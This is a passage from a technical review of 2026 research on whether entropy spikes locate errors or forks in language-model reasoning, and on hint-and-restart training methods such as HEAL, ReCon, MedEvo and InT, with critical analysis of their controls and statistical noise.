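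Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tracked the success probability through whole solutions, using 128 rollouts at each point for a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They proved that among solutions that end correctly, the success probability rises on average with every token. But across six models on AIME 2024, it rose steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of individual correct solutions. A sharp rise within a short stretch, which they call an insight or a jump, occurred in 36 to 62 per cent.

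Sharp drops in success probability were also common in these correct solutions, occurring in 5 per cent of those by Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 40 per cent of those by Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-0.6B. A drop therefore doesn't prove that a solution has failed, and a method that restarted at every drop would discard many solutions that would have recovered.

The steps that raised the success probability were not always the ones a person would pick. In one solution, Qwen2.5-1.5B's chance of success rose little when it completed what looked like the hard part of the problem. It rose far more when the model used that result to calculate a second quantity and added the two. The study didn't test whether entropy was high at these steps, which is the comparison most needed to evaluate an entropy-based locator.

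### Testing whether a high-entropy token is a fork

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo use entropy only to shortlist possible forks in a model's reasoning. They trained models to decide whether two figures in a company's financial reports refer to the same fact. In each response, they took the five positions with the highest entropy and replaced the token at each one with its three most likely alternatives in turn. They sampled ten continuations from each replacement and counted a position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations ended in a different answer.

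This discards positions where the model is only choosing between, say, "company" and "company's". It takes 150 continuations per response and misses low-entropy forks, because they never make the shortlist.

The test also lacks a baseline, since the team did not sample continuations from the original token. Suppose 40 per cent of continuations would reach a different answer whichever token the model wrote at this position. An alternative would then pass the test by chance 17 per cent of the time, and at least one of three alternatives would pass 42 per cent of the time. Harmless synonyms would therefore often count as forks on questions where the model's answer varies anyway. Running ten continuations from the original token would reveal the problem.

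In models given worked examples before reinforcement learning, the forks that passed tended to be words tied to the task, such as "different" and "annual". In models trained by reinforcement learning alone, more of them were general connectives, such as "but" and "because". So a connective can pass a test based on outcomes, although without the baseline it isn't clear how many of these were real forks.

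#### Banning words altogether

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, tested which tokens a model needs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one and picked 200 tokens on which the two still disagreed. They then stopped the model from writing each of these tokens in turn, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500 and on an instruction-following test. The change in accuracy was unrelated to the token's average entropy, with correlations no larger than 0.07 in either direction.

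This is only weak evidence against entropy, because the experiment found few clear effects for any signal to predict. Only seven bans on the mathematics test and three on the other lowered accuracy by at least a point with p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce about ten such results on each test, and none of them survived a correction for the number of tokens tried. All ten effects were in the same direction, so some of the words may matter. But if most of the measured changes are noise, even a good signal could not correlate with them.

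A ban also tests something different from a fork, because it removes a word everywhere, even though the same word can be decisive in one place and trivial in another. The model can often use a synonym instead.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment puts in place of the original text. The worked example gives three different rankings of the same three steps:

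| | Step 1, the opening | Step 2, the method | Step 3, the false product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the choice | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Change in success probability when the model writes the step | None | −38 points | −5 points |
| Gain from replacing the step with the best alternative | None | +95 points | +100 points |

The second row comes from the model's own rollouts, as in the study by Bachmann and colleagues, and gives more weight to the choice of method. The third row comes from a teacher that knows the right product, and here the error matters most. If the teacher intervenes only where entropy is high, it never corrects that error.

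The subject also matters. In mathematics written in words, many important choices are between phrases, and the model's uncertainty about them shows in its next-token probabilities. But a model that misreads a diagram or has learned a false fact can be confident at the point where a different token would lead to a correct solution.

Neither Bogdan and colleagues nor Bachmann and colleagues marked the first error in their solutions, so their results don't show how often an influential step is also wrong. Measuring this would require labelling the first error and running rollouts on the same solutions, with restarts from the entropy peak, the labelled error and a random step.

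## Repairing failed solutions with a hint at the entropy surge

A repair method can use a less precise signal than an error detector needs, because a model that restarts before its mistake, with some help, may reach a correct solution even if the mistake's exact location is unknown. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom released HEAL (Hindsight Entropy-Assisted Learning) in March 2026. It restarts failed solutions at an early rise in entropy and gives the model the correct answer as a hint. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same acronym for an unrelated method, which keeps entropy from collapsing when reinforcement learning has few training examples.

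### Problems the teacher never solves

Rejection sampling gives a student no training examples from problems its teacher never solves, a limit that Zhang and colleagues call the "Teacher Ceiling". Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts on 13 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems, which is probably four of the 30.

The team concludes that more sampling would not remove the ceiling. Sixty-four failures on a problem are weak evidence for this, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving it fails 64 times in a row about half the time. But extra sampling helped little in the team's experiments, where raising attempts per training problem from 30 to 128 improved the students' average accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

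Their alternative is to help the teacher by giving it the correct final answer. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, which covers the tasks a learner can do with help but not alone. The method works only on problems with known answers, and the team also expects it to fail where the teacher lacks the necessary knowledge altogether.

### The breakpoint rule

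HEAL needs a place to restart each failed solution. Zhang and colleagues call it the critical reasoning breakpoint and define it as

t* = argmax { H(t) − H(t−1) : 1 < t < L/3 } − 1

H(t) is the entropy of step t and L is the number of steps. The rule finds the largest rise in step entropy within the first third of the solution, then goes back one step.

Here is an example with 18 steps:

| Step | Step entropy | Change from the step before | Within the search? |
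|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | – | No |
| 2 | 0.34 | +0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.72 | +0.41 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.66 | −0.06 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.25 | – | No |
| 11 | 0.95 | +0.70 | No |

A third of 18 is 6, so the search covers steps 2 to 5. The largest rise in that range is at step 4, so HEAL goes back one step, keeps steps 1 to 3 and discards the rest. The surge at step 11 is larger but falls outside the search range.

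The rule skips step 5, where the model is almost as uncertain as at step 4, because it uses the rise in entropy rather than the level. It can also pick out an ordinary step that follows one with unusually low entropy. For example, if step 3 were a routine calculation with an entropy of 0.05, a step 4 with an entropy of 0.40 would produce a rise of 0.35. Very short steps add noise because their entropy is averaged over only a few tokens.

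The rule has no minimum size for a surge, so it returns a breakpoint for any solution of at least seven steps. If entropy only falls during the first third, the rule picks the point where it falls least. Longer solutions have more candidate points. A 150-step solution has 48, and the largest of 48 noisy differences can easily come from a quirk of wording.

### Restarting with the answer in view

The teacher then receives a prompt with the correct answer and the kept steps, and writes a new solution from there. The hint does not identify the mistake or suggest a method.

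The earlier problem, 25 × 16 − 25 × 12, shows how knowing the answer can help. Suppose the model has already decided to compute the two products separately. Without help, it writes in 95 per cent of attempts that 25 × 12 is 325. If it knows that the answer is 100, it can subtract 100 from 400 and write 300. Every line of the new solution is correct, even though the model obtained the product from the answer. On a harder problem, it might use a false claim to reach the answer. HEAL therefore passes the repaired solutions through a filter called PURE, which tries to remove those that only work back from the answer.

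Including the answer in the prompt also makes the choice of breakpoint less critical. The model can use the answer wherever it restarts, and the answer may even help the model find a mistake in the kept steps, so a restart from a poor position can still end correctly. However, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the model could have copied it from the prompt.

Training on such solutions can make a model less accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B solve the same problems with and without seeing the answer, kept only the correct solutions, and trained the model on one set or the other. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 95.1 per cent after training on solutions written without the answer, and 78.9 per cent after training on solutions written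 to reach a given answer. On AIME problems, the figures were 71.7 and 44.4 per cent. Most of the loss came from the instruction to produce reasoning that arrives at the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but used more neutral wording, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about one point.

HEAL's repairs differ from those solutions in ways that may protect the student. Each repair begins with steps that the teacher wrote without the answer, whereas the most harmful solutions in the study by Lee and colleagues stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also mix the repairs with a larger number of ordinary solutions, and their students had more room to improve than Qwen3-8B, which was already close to the maximum on MATH-500.

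### Building the training set

The training set was 919 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023. The teacher first attempted each one 30 times. If fewer than 15 attempts were right, it made another 30 attempts with the answer in the prompt from the start, which the team calls a global hint. If at most one of the original 30 was right, the team also took ten of the failed solutions and generated 20 repairs of each.

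| Set | Problems | What the teacher saw besides the problem | Solutions in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Those it could solve unaided | Nothing | 5,777 |
| Hint | Fewer than 15 of 30 attempts right | The answer | 1,108 |
| Repair | At most one of 30 attempts right | The answer and the kept steps | 2,544 |

Repairs make up 27 per cent of the final set, and they may come from few problems. The filter removed a fifth of the repaired solutions, so there were about 3,180 before filtering. Each problem could have up to 200 repairs, so all of them could have come from as few as 16 problems.

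The team trains the student in three stages. The first uses only the base set, the second adds the hint set, and the third adds the repairs, which the team typically repeats to give them more weight. The team wants the student to learn ordinary solutions before the hardest ones, and to keep seeing the ordinary ones so that it doesn't forget them.

In the team's test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest student, averaged 58.9 per cent across five benchmarks when trained in stages and 54.7 per cent when trained on everything at once. The order of the material may explain only part of this difference, because staging can also mean more training. If every stage lasts the same number of epochs (passes through its data), the student processes 2.3 times as many solutions as in a single mixed stage, not counting the extra weight on repairs.

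### Main results

Three students took part: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, 675 olympiad problems from OlympiadBench, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the average accuracies:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 25.1% | 60.9% |
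| Rejection sampling, 30 attempts | 49.3% | 35.2% | 63.1% |
| Rejection sampling, cost-matched | 51.1% | 36.5% | 63.7% |
| Curriculum training | 51.7% | 36.8% | 64.3% |
| HEAL | 58.9% | 42.6% | 66.5% |

The most useful comparison is with ordinary rejection sampling on a budget comparable to HEAL's, which keeps only solutions with correct answers and makes no local repairs. HEAL beat this baseline by 7.8, 6.1 and 2.8 points, so extra sampling alone doesn't account for the gains. The curriculum baseline, which trains in stages of increasing difficulty, did only slightly better than the budget-matched one.

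HEAL's largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the 14-billion-parameter student reached 53.96 per cent, 17.5 points above the best baseline. GPQA scores were also 1.8 to 3.5 points above the best baseline, although all the training problems were mathematical.

The answer hint alone does not explain HEAL's results. STaR, an older method in which a model writes a justification for a known answer, did worse than ordinary rejection sampling with all three students. HEAL combines the hint with restarts, filtering and staged training, and these parts seem to depend on one another. Removing any one of local repair, the filter or the stages from the 14-billion-parameter student's training lowered its average score by 4.2 to 4.8 points. These losses add up to 13.5 points, more than HEAL's entire 9.6-point advantage over rejection sampling with 30 attempts, so they do not measure each part's separate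 contribution.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of related training methods, lists controls that such experiments need, including a comparison at equal compute, newer benchmarks alongside older ones, and at least one model from outside the Qwen family. The last is needed because even a random training signal can raise Qwen models' scores. HEAL's experiments include all three, and its advantage was smallest with Gemma, the only student that isn't a Qwen model. The review also lists a control in which the extra information is random or absent. The HEAL team did not run the natural version of this control, which would restart from the same breakpoint without the answer, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the restart from the effect of the hint.

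### How much depends on the place

The experiment most relevant to entropy is a random-position control, in which Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with random breakpoints. They also trained a version that relied on global hints instead of local repair. Both tests used the 14-billion-parameter student. The last two columns below split the total gain into the gain from repairing at a random place and the additional gain from using the entropy surge.

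| Benchmark | No local repair | Random breakpoint | Entropy breakpoint | Gain from repair | Gain from place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.29 | 50.21 | 53.96 | +7.92 | +3.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.42 | 36.46 | 40.42 | +1.04 | +3.96 |
| MATH-500 | 89.58 | 89.60 | 90.63 | +0.02 | +1.03 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.35 | 57.93 | 62.28 | −0.42 | +4.35 |
| GPQA | 46.34 | 46.28 | 47.22 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
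| Average | 54.4 | 56.1 | 58.9 | +1.7 | +2.8 |

On AIME 2024, about two-thirds of the gain came from repairing the solutions at all, and one-third from choosing where to repair them. But on average over five benchmarks, the choice of where to repair accounted for 62 per cent of the gain.

The two splits differ because nearly all of the measured benefit of random repair comes from AIME 2024. On the other four benchmarks, random repair added an average of 0.15 points, while using the entropy surge added another 2.6. It would be strange if thousands of worked solutions to very hard problems helped with one year's AIME and almost nothing else. Perhaps random restarts produce so many poor solutions that the harm cancels the benefit on most tests. Or the version with random breakpoints may have done unusually well by chance on the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

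#### How large the noise is

A gain of 3.75 points on AIME 2024 means solving about one more of its 30 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that single-run scores on small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging 16 attempts per problem.

Some noise remains in these scores. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points for AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 attempts. With 16 attempts, these would be about 1.0 to 1.7 points, and the difference between two scores would have a standard error of 1.4 to 2.4 points. On AIME 2024, the gain from the hint's placement is therefore between 1.6 and 2.7 standard errors, without accounting for the small number of problems.

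HEAL's error margins are surprisingly small. For example, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 33.33 ± 0.00 on AIME 2025. The margin is the standard deviation over repeated decoding runs, so the model must have solved exactly ten problems in every run. This is hard to reconcile with the variation other researchers have measured, so the published margins are a poor guide to how much the scores would change if the experiment were repeated.

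OlympiadBench provides better evidence that it matters where the hint is inserted. The gain of 4.35 points there means about 29 more problems solved out of 675, too many to attribute to random sampling of answers.

Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Two models trained on the same data can differ because the data came in a different order or the training started from different random values. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was roughly twice as large as the usual sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions, but in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, three training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. HEAL's error margins cover only variation from decoding. If the standard deviation between training runs were one point on the five-benchmark average, the 2.8-point gain from placement would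 be two standard errors and the 1.7-point gain from repair would be 1.2.

The entropy rule probably did better than random positions for this student, and the best estimate of its advantage is about three points. It is less certain that repair at a random position helps at all, because much of that result comes from a single small test. The control also used the student for which HEAL worked best. With Gemma, the entire method gained only 2.8 points over the cost-matched baseline.

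#### What the control compares

In the no-repair version, the teacher makes 30 hinted attempts at each very hard problem, and local repair adds 200 more. Some of the benefit of repair may therefore come from having more examples of the hardest problems, rather than from how the teacher produced them. Similarly, random breakpoints could have yielded fewer usable solutions than entropy breakpoints, so the two students may have trained on different amounts of data.

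Researchers could test this more directly by restarting the same failed solutions from entropy breakpoints and from random ones, then counting how often the new reasoning is valid. They could also label the first error in each failed solution and check whether it comes before or after the breakpoint. Zhang and colleagues had a language model audit the reasoning in a sample of HEAL's repairs, but they compared the two kinds of breakpoint only by the student's final accuracy. That measure does not show whether the entropy surge was near an error.

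It is also unclear from the description whether the control's random breakpoints came from the first third of each solution or from anywhere in it. If they came from anywhere, the three-point difference includes the benefit of restarting early, which doesn't require measuring entropy.

### Why the search stops after the first third

Zhang and colleagues limit the search to correct mistakes in planning rather than slips in calculation. They think everything in a solution depends on its opening, so a mistake there makes the rest worthless even if all the later arithmetic is right. The early failure onsets that Zhu and colleagues found fit this view.

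Experiments that insert errors into chains of thought give mixed evidence on whether earlier errors do more harm. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), an inserted error carried through to the final answer 33.5 per cent of the time when it came early, 27.4 per cent in the middle and 22.5 per cent late. But an early error usually has more steps left to affect. Among cases with three or four steps remaining, the rates showed no steady trend, at 29.4, 23.1 and 30.6 per cent, and task difficulty mattered more than position.

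*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also found that the position of an inserted passage had a modest effect. In one set of results, recovery was 75 per cent when an unrelated passage appeared a tenth of the way through and 83 per cent when it appeared nine-tenths of the way through. In another set, recovery stayed close to 90 per cent wherever the passage appeared.

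A different team, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), found the reverse in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. When they inserted errors into correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue from there, later errors were more likely to make the final answer wrong. Their explanation is that a model can still detect an early error in later steps, but near the end its result is largely fixed. GSM8K solutions take only two to eight steps, so this finding may not hold for long attempts at olympiad problems.

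None of these experiments shows where errors lie in failed solutions, which is what matters for HEAL. If models often recover from early errors, those errors will be rarer in failed solutions. *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a language model to find the first error in wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B to multiple-choice mathematics problems. Only 19.6 per cent of the first errors were in the first quarter of the solution, and 33.2 per cent were in the last. If errors are spread evenly within each quarter, about 73 per cent come after the first third.

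HEAL can't locate any of these later errors, but it may still repair them. Suppose the mistake in the 18-step example is at step 11. Restarting after step 3 removes it, along with seven valid steps. The teacher then has to redo those steps and may repeat the mistake because nothing has identified it, although the correct answer might help the teacher detect it.

An early mistake can cause more trouble because HEAL goes back only one step from the surge. If the error is at step 2 and the surge is at step 4, HEAL keeps the error and has the teacher build on it. The restart can then fail even though the mistake did cause the surge.

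Restarting early is therefore useful in itself, because the kept text contains fewer errors. The next table shows how often the kept steps would be free of errors if the breakpoint were random. The first row uses the positions from the multiple-choice problems, and the second uses Zhu and colleagues' finding that 85 per cent of failures begin in the first 30 per cent of a solution. Both rows assume errors are spread evenly within each range.

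| Where the first errors are | Random breakpoint anywhere | Random breakpoint in the first third |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 55% | 87% |
| Mostly early | 23% | 53% |

In both cases, limiting a random breakpoint to the first third raises the share of error-free beginnings by about 30 percentage points. An entropy rule would have to beat the figures in the right-hand column to show that using the surge helps beyond this limit.

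Zhang and colleagues chose the one-third limit by experiment, using the same 14-billion-parameter student and 500 problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set. Accuracy was highest when the search covered the first third, and lower when it covered a quarter or less, or half or more. They take this as confirmation that early planning errors are the ones to repair.

The peak at an intermediate limit could also occur if the breakpoint within the limit were random. With a limit near zero, HEAL keeps almost none of the original solution and becomes much like a global hint, while a larger limit makes the kept text more likely to contain the mistake. The best limit may also differ for AIME problems, whose solutions tend to be longer, or for a teacher that makes its mistakes later.

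## Other ways of choosing where training hints and retries go

HEAL restarts a failed solution at an early rise in entropy and also shows the model the correct answer, so its results depend on both where it restarts and the help it gives. Other methods from 2026 vary the place and the help separately. One uses entropy to choose the place and gives no help, another has a stronger model check the place chosen using entropy, and several don't use entropy.

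### Branching at a jump in entropy

*ReCon* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) trains models to answer questions from documents that may contradict one another or what the model remembers. It retries questions on which every attempt failed, since they give GRPO no training signal, and concentrates on whichever kind of conflict currently provides the weaker signal. For each question, it keeps one failed attempt up to a chosen token and samples new continuations from there without a hint.

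To choose the token, ReCon takes the K positions with the highest entropy and finds the one that rises most above the text just before it:

b = argmax { H(s) − (1/w) Σ H(u) }, for u from s − w to s − 1

ReCon branches at the candidate whose entropy rises most above the average over the preceding w tokens, or over fewer tokens near the start. Suppose one candidate has an entropy of 1.5 after a stretch averaging 1.2, and another has 1.1 after a stretch averaging 0.1. ReCon branches at the second because its entropy rises by 1.0, compared with 0.3 for the first, even though the first has the higher entropy.

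The team compared this rule with a random point on the same failed attempt. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of questions, measured by F1, which here means the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

| Where the extra attempts start | ConflictBank | RAMDocs | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra attempts (GRPO) | 76.59 | 53.27 | 26.85 | 29.63 |
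| The beginning | 77.52 | 54.56 | 27.02 | 29.76 |
| A random point | 78.73 | 55.34 | 30.06 | 33.91 |
| The highest-entropy token | 79.68 | 56.25 | 33.83 | 35.88 |
| The largest jump | 82.75 | 58.74 | 37.67 | 40.18 |

The methods rank in the same order on all four benchmarks. Averaged over them, moving from a random point to the largest jump accounts for 65 per cent of ReCon's gain over GRPO, close to the 62 per cent in HEAL's control. On ConflictBank, three training runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.68. If the random version varies as much, the 4.0 points by which it trails the full method are about four standard errors. The one-point difference between a random point and the highest-entropy token could be noise. Extra computation doesn't explain the result, since ReCon scored 82.43 when limited to the same number of attempts as GRPO.

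This is the clearest evidence so far that a rise in entropy is a good place to retry, but it doesn't show that the rise marks an error, because nobody labelled the errors. The random points fall anywhere in the text, so if large jumps tend to come early, part of the gain could come from restarting early, as with HEAL.

ReCon uses the correct answer only to decide which failed attempt to resume. It combines an attempt's average entropy with a "closeness" score, which compares how probable the correct answer and the model's own answer are after the attempt's reasoning. The printed formula favours attempts further from the correct answer, presumably because of a sign error. Removing entropy from this choice lowered the ConflictBank score to 80.92, and removing closeness lowered it to 78.00, slightly below the score for branching at random. Choosing the right attempt therefore mattered about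 as much as choosing the right place within it.

### Letting entropy direct an auditor

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedEvo*, use entropy only to suggest where a stronger model should look. Their student, Qwen3.5-9B, answers medical questions about images such as X-rays and heart traces. For each step of a failed solution, MedEvo averages two numbers, the mean token entropy and the 90th percentile, so that a few very uncertain words can raise the score of a long step:

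E(k) = ½ · mean + ½ · 90th percentile

It also calculates how far E(k) exceeds its average over the previous three steps. It rescales E(k) and this rise to between 0 and 1 within the solution, adds them, and selects the step with the highest total along with its two neighbours. Unlike HEAL, it searches the whole solution and counts a high level of entropy as well as a rise.

An auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then reads the question, the images, the solution and the entropy values, but not the correct answer. It is instructed to inspect the suggested region first, trace the reasoning backwards, and look elsewhere if the error began earlier. It returns the first error that matters, the last valid step and a short hint. The student then gets up to five attempts to continue from the last valid step.

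With one attempt, MedEvo accepted 25.2 per cent of repairs when it used entropy to suggest a region and 19.8 per cent when it did not. With eight attempts, the figures were 40.9 and 35.8 per cent. Each setting had 45,000 attempts, so the gap of about five points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment lacks a control that points the auditor to a random region. A suggestion might help simply by making the auditor examine a few steps closely, wherever they are. Also, a repair is accepted only if it reaches the right answer and its average surprisal per token under the student exceeds that of the original wrong text by 0.02 to 0.30 nats. At an uncertain point, the student assigns similar probabilities to alternative continuations, so repairs that begin there may meet the surprisal condition more often even if they are no nearer the error.

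A higher acceptance rate does not guarantee better training either. Repairs succeeded less often for the 8,000 questions with the longest failed solutions than for 8,000 random questions (55.7 against 67.5 per cent), yet the student trained on the former became more accurate (66.78 against 64.35 per cent). The direct test of the entropy suggestion would be to train one student on repairs made with it and another on repairs made without it.

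#### Error rates at different levels of entropy

Wang and colleagues also report that the share of faulty steps rose from 16.2 to 64.1 per cent across five levels of entropy. They rescaled entropy within each solution, which largely keeps hard questions from creating this pattern just by having both more errors and more entropy. The levels cover only the upper half of the scale, from 0.5 to 1.

However, the labels came from the auditor, which had seen the entropy values and been told to start where they were highest. This may have led it to find more fault with uncertain steps. These figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison by Wei and colleagues, which used labels from experts who had no such guidance. That comparison found almost no difference in entropy change between first errors and correct steps. Even if the auditor's labels are accurate, more than a third of the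 most uncertain steps contained no errors.

#### What the hint contributed

Four versions of the first training round show how much the results depended on the rest of the procedure. Before training, the student averaged 65.57 per cent on seven medical benchmarks.

| Help for the student | Where it resumed | Successful repairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The beginning | 36.7% | 61.16% |
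| Hint for the type of error | The beginning | 57.8% | 63.20% |
| Generic hint | After the last valid step | 64.5% | 64.20% |
| Hint for the type of error | After the last valid step | 71.8% | 67.22% |

Only the last version improved on the untrained student. With the same kind of hint, keeping the valid steps added four points, so the auditor's choice of boundary probably mattered. Two human reviewers judged 84.5 per cent of the boundaries valid. After two more rounds, accuracy reached 69.12 per cent, compared with 66.93 per cent for a student that imitated a stronger model's solutions.

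Using more hints per failed solution did not help much. Accuracy was 66.78 per cent with one hint, 67.01 with three, 66.74 with five and 64.10 with eight. The differences among the first three are within the variation between training runs, but the drop at eight is larger than that variation.

A hint can also reveal a lot without stating the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the student wrote that a chest X-ray showed no clear blunting at the lower corners of the lungs and no curved fluid line. The hint was to check again for those two signs. The student then reported seeing both and correctly diagnosed fluid around the lungs. It may have looked more carefully, or may have taken the hint as a description of the image. The reviewers judged that the image supported the reasoning in 78.5 per cent of repairs.

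### Comparing the attempt with a reference solution

Many mathematical training sets include full worked solutions. In *InT* (intervention training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the worked solution to the model that failed the problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model compares the solution with its own attempt, identifies its first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. The team discards replacements that contain the final answer, and the model then continues from the new step without seeing the worked solution.

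The team tested this on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts:

| Text the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| The same steps and the original error | 0.071% | 29 |
| The same steps and a correction written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |
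| The same steps and a correction written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

The paper gives 32 rollouts per problem, but the success rates and the counts of solved problems can't both come from that many rollouts, since solving 31 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.29 per cent. Both measures still rank the five versions in the same order.

Returning to the point just before the error barely helped on these problems, but in the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, restarting from the true location of the error fixed up to 44 per cent of wrong answers. Their model had made slips on tasks it could often do, whereas here the model rarely produces the right next step, even after many tries.

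Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the steps before the error, followed by the correction, and leave out the rest of the solution. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once after this training, compared with 111 when the training text also included the rest of the solution. The team thinks that copying complete solutions leaves the model with fewer alternatives to explore during later reinforcement learning.

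After reinforcement learning, InT averaged 33.72 per cent, compared with 28.26 for reinforcement learning alone and 28.56 for a version with hints. These averages include accuracy on the training problems. On the four test sets alone, InT averaged 34.9 per cent, reinforcement learning alone 32.0 and the version with hints 29.9, so InT's advantage over reinforcement learning alone is 3.0 points rather than 5.5.

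InT has no control for where the correction goes. The team could have asked the model to correct a random step, or the step with the largest rise in entropy, while still showing it the reference solution. Such corrections might work nearly as well if most of the benefit comes from inserting an idea from the reference solution anywhere in the attempt. There is some reason to doubt this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro placed more than 60 per cent of first errors after the fiftieth step, so a correction near the beginning would often come long before the model needed it.

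### Hints in front of the problem

Another approach puts the hint before the reasoning starts, which means choosing what information to include rather than where in a failed attempt to insert it.

In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a stronger language model divide the reference solution into pieces and score each one for novelty, difficulty and how much later steps depend on it. During reinforcement learning, they put the highest-scoring pieces in front of the problem and gradually remove them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.6 per cent accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 58.7 per cent with random pieces, 60.4 per cent with the first quarter of the solution and 56.5 per cent with the first half.

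This is a random control for the content of a hint, and choosing the content made a difference of about four points. But the scores are a model's judgement of what should help. Comparing rollouts with and without each piece would measure its actual effect. The poor result for the first half of the solution fits the MedEvo finding that too much help can make training less effective.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) always uses the beginning of a human-written solution as the hint. The model trains on hard problems both with and without this prefix, so that what it learns with the prefix can carry over to solving problems without it. The trained model solved 10 per cent more of the hard training problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On recent competition problems, its accuracy was up to 58 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the untrained model.

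They also tried to encourage exploration by rewarding high token entropy. Entropy then grew out of control, and the share of hard problems with at least one correct attempt stayed close to the share under ordinary reinforcement learning. More randomness didn't help the model find the idea it was missing, which fits the InT result that resampling alone rarely solves such problems.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiLL, in which a second model learns to write the hints. Given a failed attempt and the reference solution, this model adds a hint to the question. Its reward is higher when the hint leads to a mixture of right and wrong attempts, because GRPO learns only from mixed groups. In a group of eight attempts, a mixture occurs 8 per cent of the time if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and 99 per cent of the time if the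 chance is 50 per cent.

The reward is lower if the correct solutions depend heavily on the hint. HiLL measures this dependence, called hint reliance, as the log-probability of a solution with the hint minus its log-probability without it. If ρ is the average over correct solutions, p(hint) the success probability with the hint and p the success probability without it, then

p ≥ p(hint) · exp(−ρ)

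The bound follows because ρ equals ln(p(hint)/p) plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. If a hint raises the success rate to 50 per cent and ρ is 2 nats, the model must succeed at least 6.8 per cent of the time without the hint.

The guarantee is very weak for long solutions. A difference of 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens makes ρ equal to 20, and the lower limit falls to about one in a billion. Xia and colleagues therefore divide ρ by the number of tokens, which gives a usable score but not a valid bound. This score is the difference between the solution's log perplexity without the hint and with it, so perplexity can help choose a hint even where it can't find an error. With two small models, the team reports better results than GRPO and earlier hint methods.

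### What entropy adds to an auditor or a reference solution

| Method | What chooses the place | Help for the new attempt | Random-place control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Early rise in step entropy | The correct answer | Yes |
| ReCon | Jump in token entropy | None | Yes |
| MedEvo | Entropy, then an auditor | A hint without the answer | No |
| InT | Comparison with a reference solution | A corrected step | No |

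An auditor or a reference solution can show which step is invalid, but not what else the student might have written there. Entropy gives some information about those alternatives. In the example of 25 × 16 − 25 × 12, an auditor would point to the false product, but entropy is higher where the student chooses a method, which is the better place to retry without help.

Entropy should therefore be most useful when the new attempt gets no help, and less useful when it is given the correction. ReCon's large gain fits this prediction, but HEAL also gained from choosing where to intervene, even though it shows the model the answer. The methods differ in too many other ways for a comparison to confirm or refute the prediction.

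Another benefit could be saving the auditor's time, but MedEvo doesn't currently do this because its auditor reads the whole solution. A useful test would show the auditor only the suggested region and the steps before it, and measure how often the auditor still finds the error.

Researchers could run the simplest missing comparison without any training. An auditor that had not seen the entropy values would mark the first error in each failed solution, and the researchers would count how often that error fell inside MedEvo's three-step region. In a ten-step solution, a region around a random step would contain the error 28 per cent of the time if errors were spread evenly across the steps.

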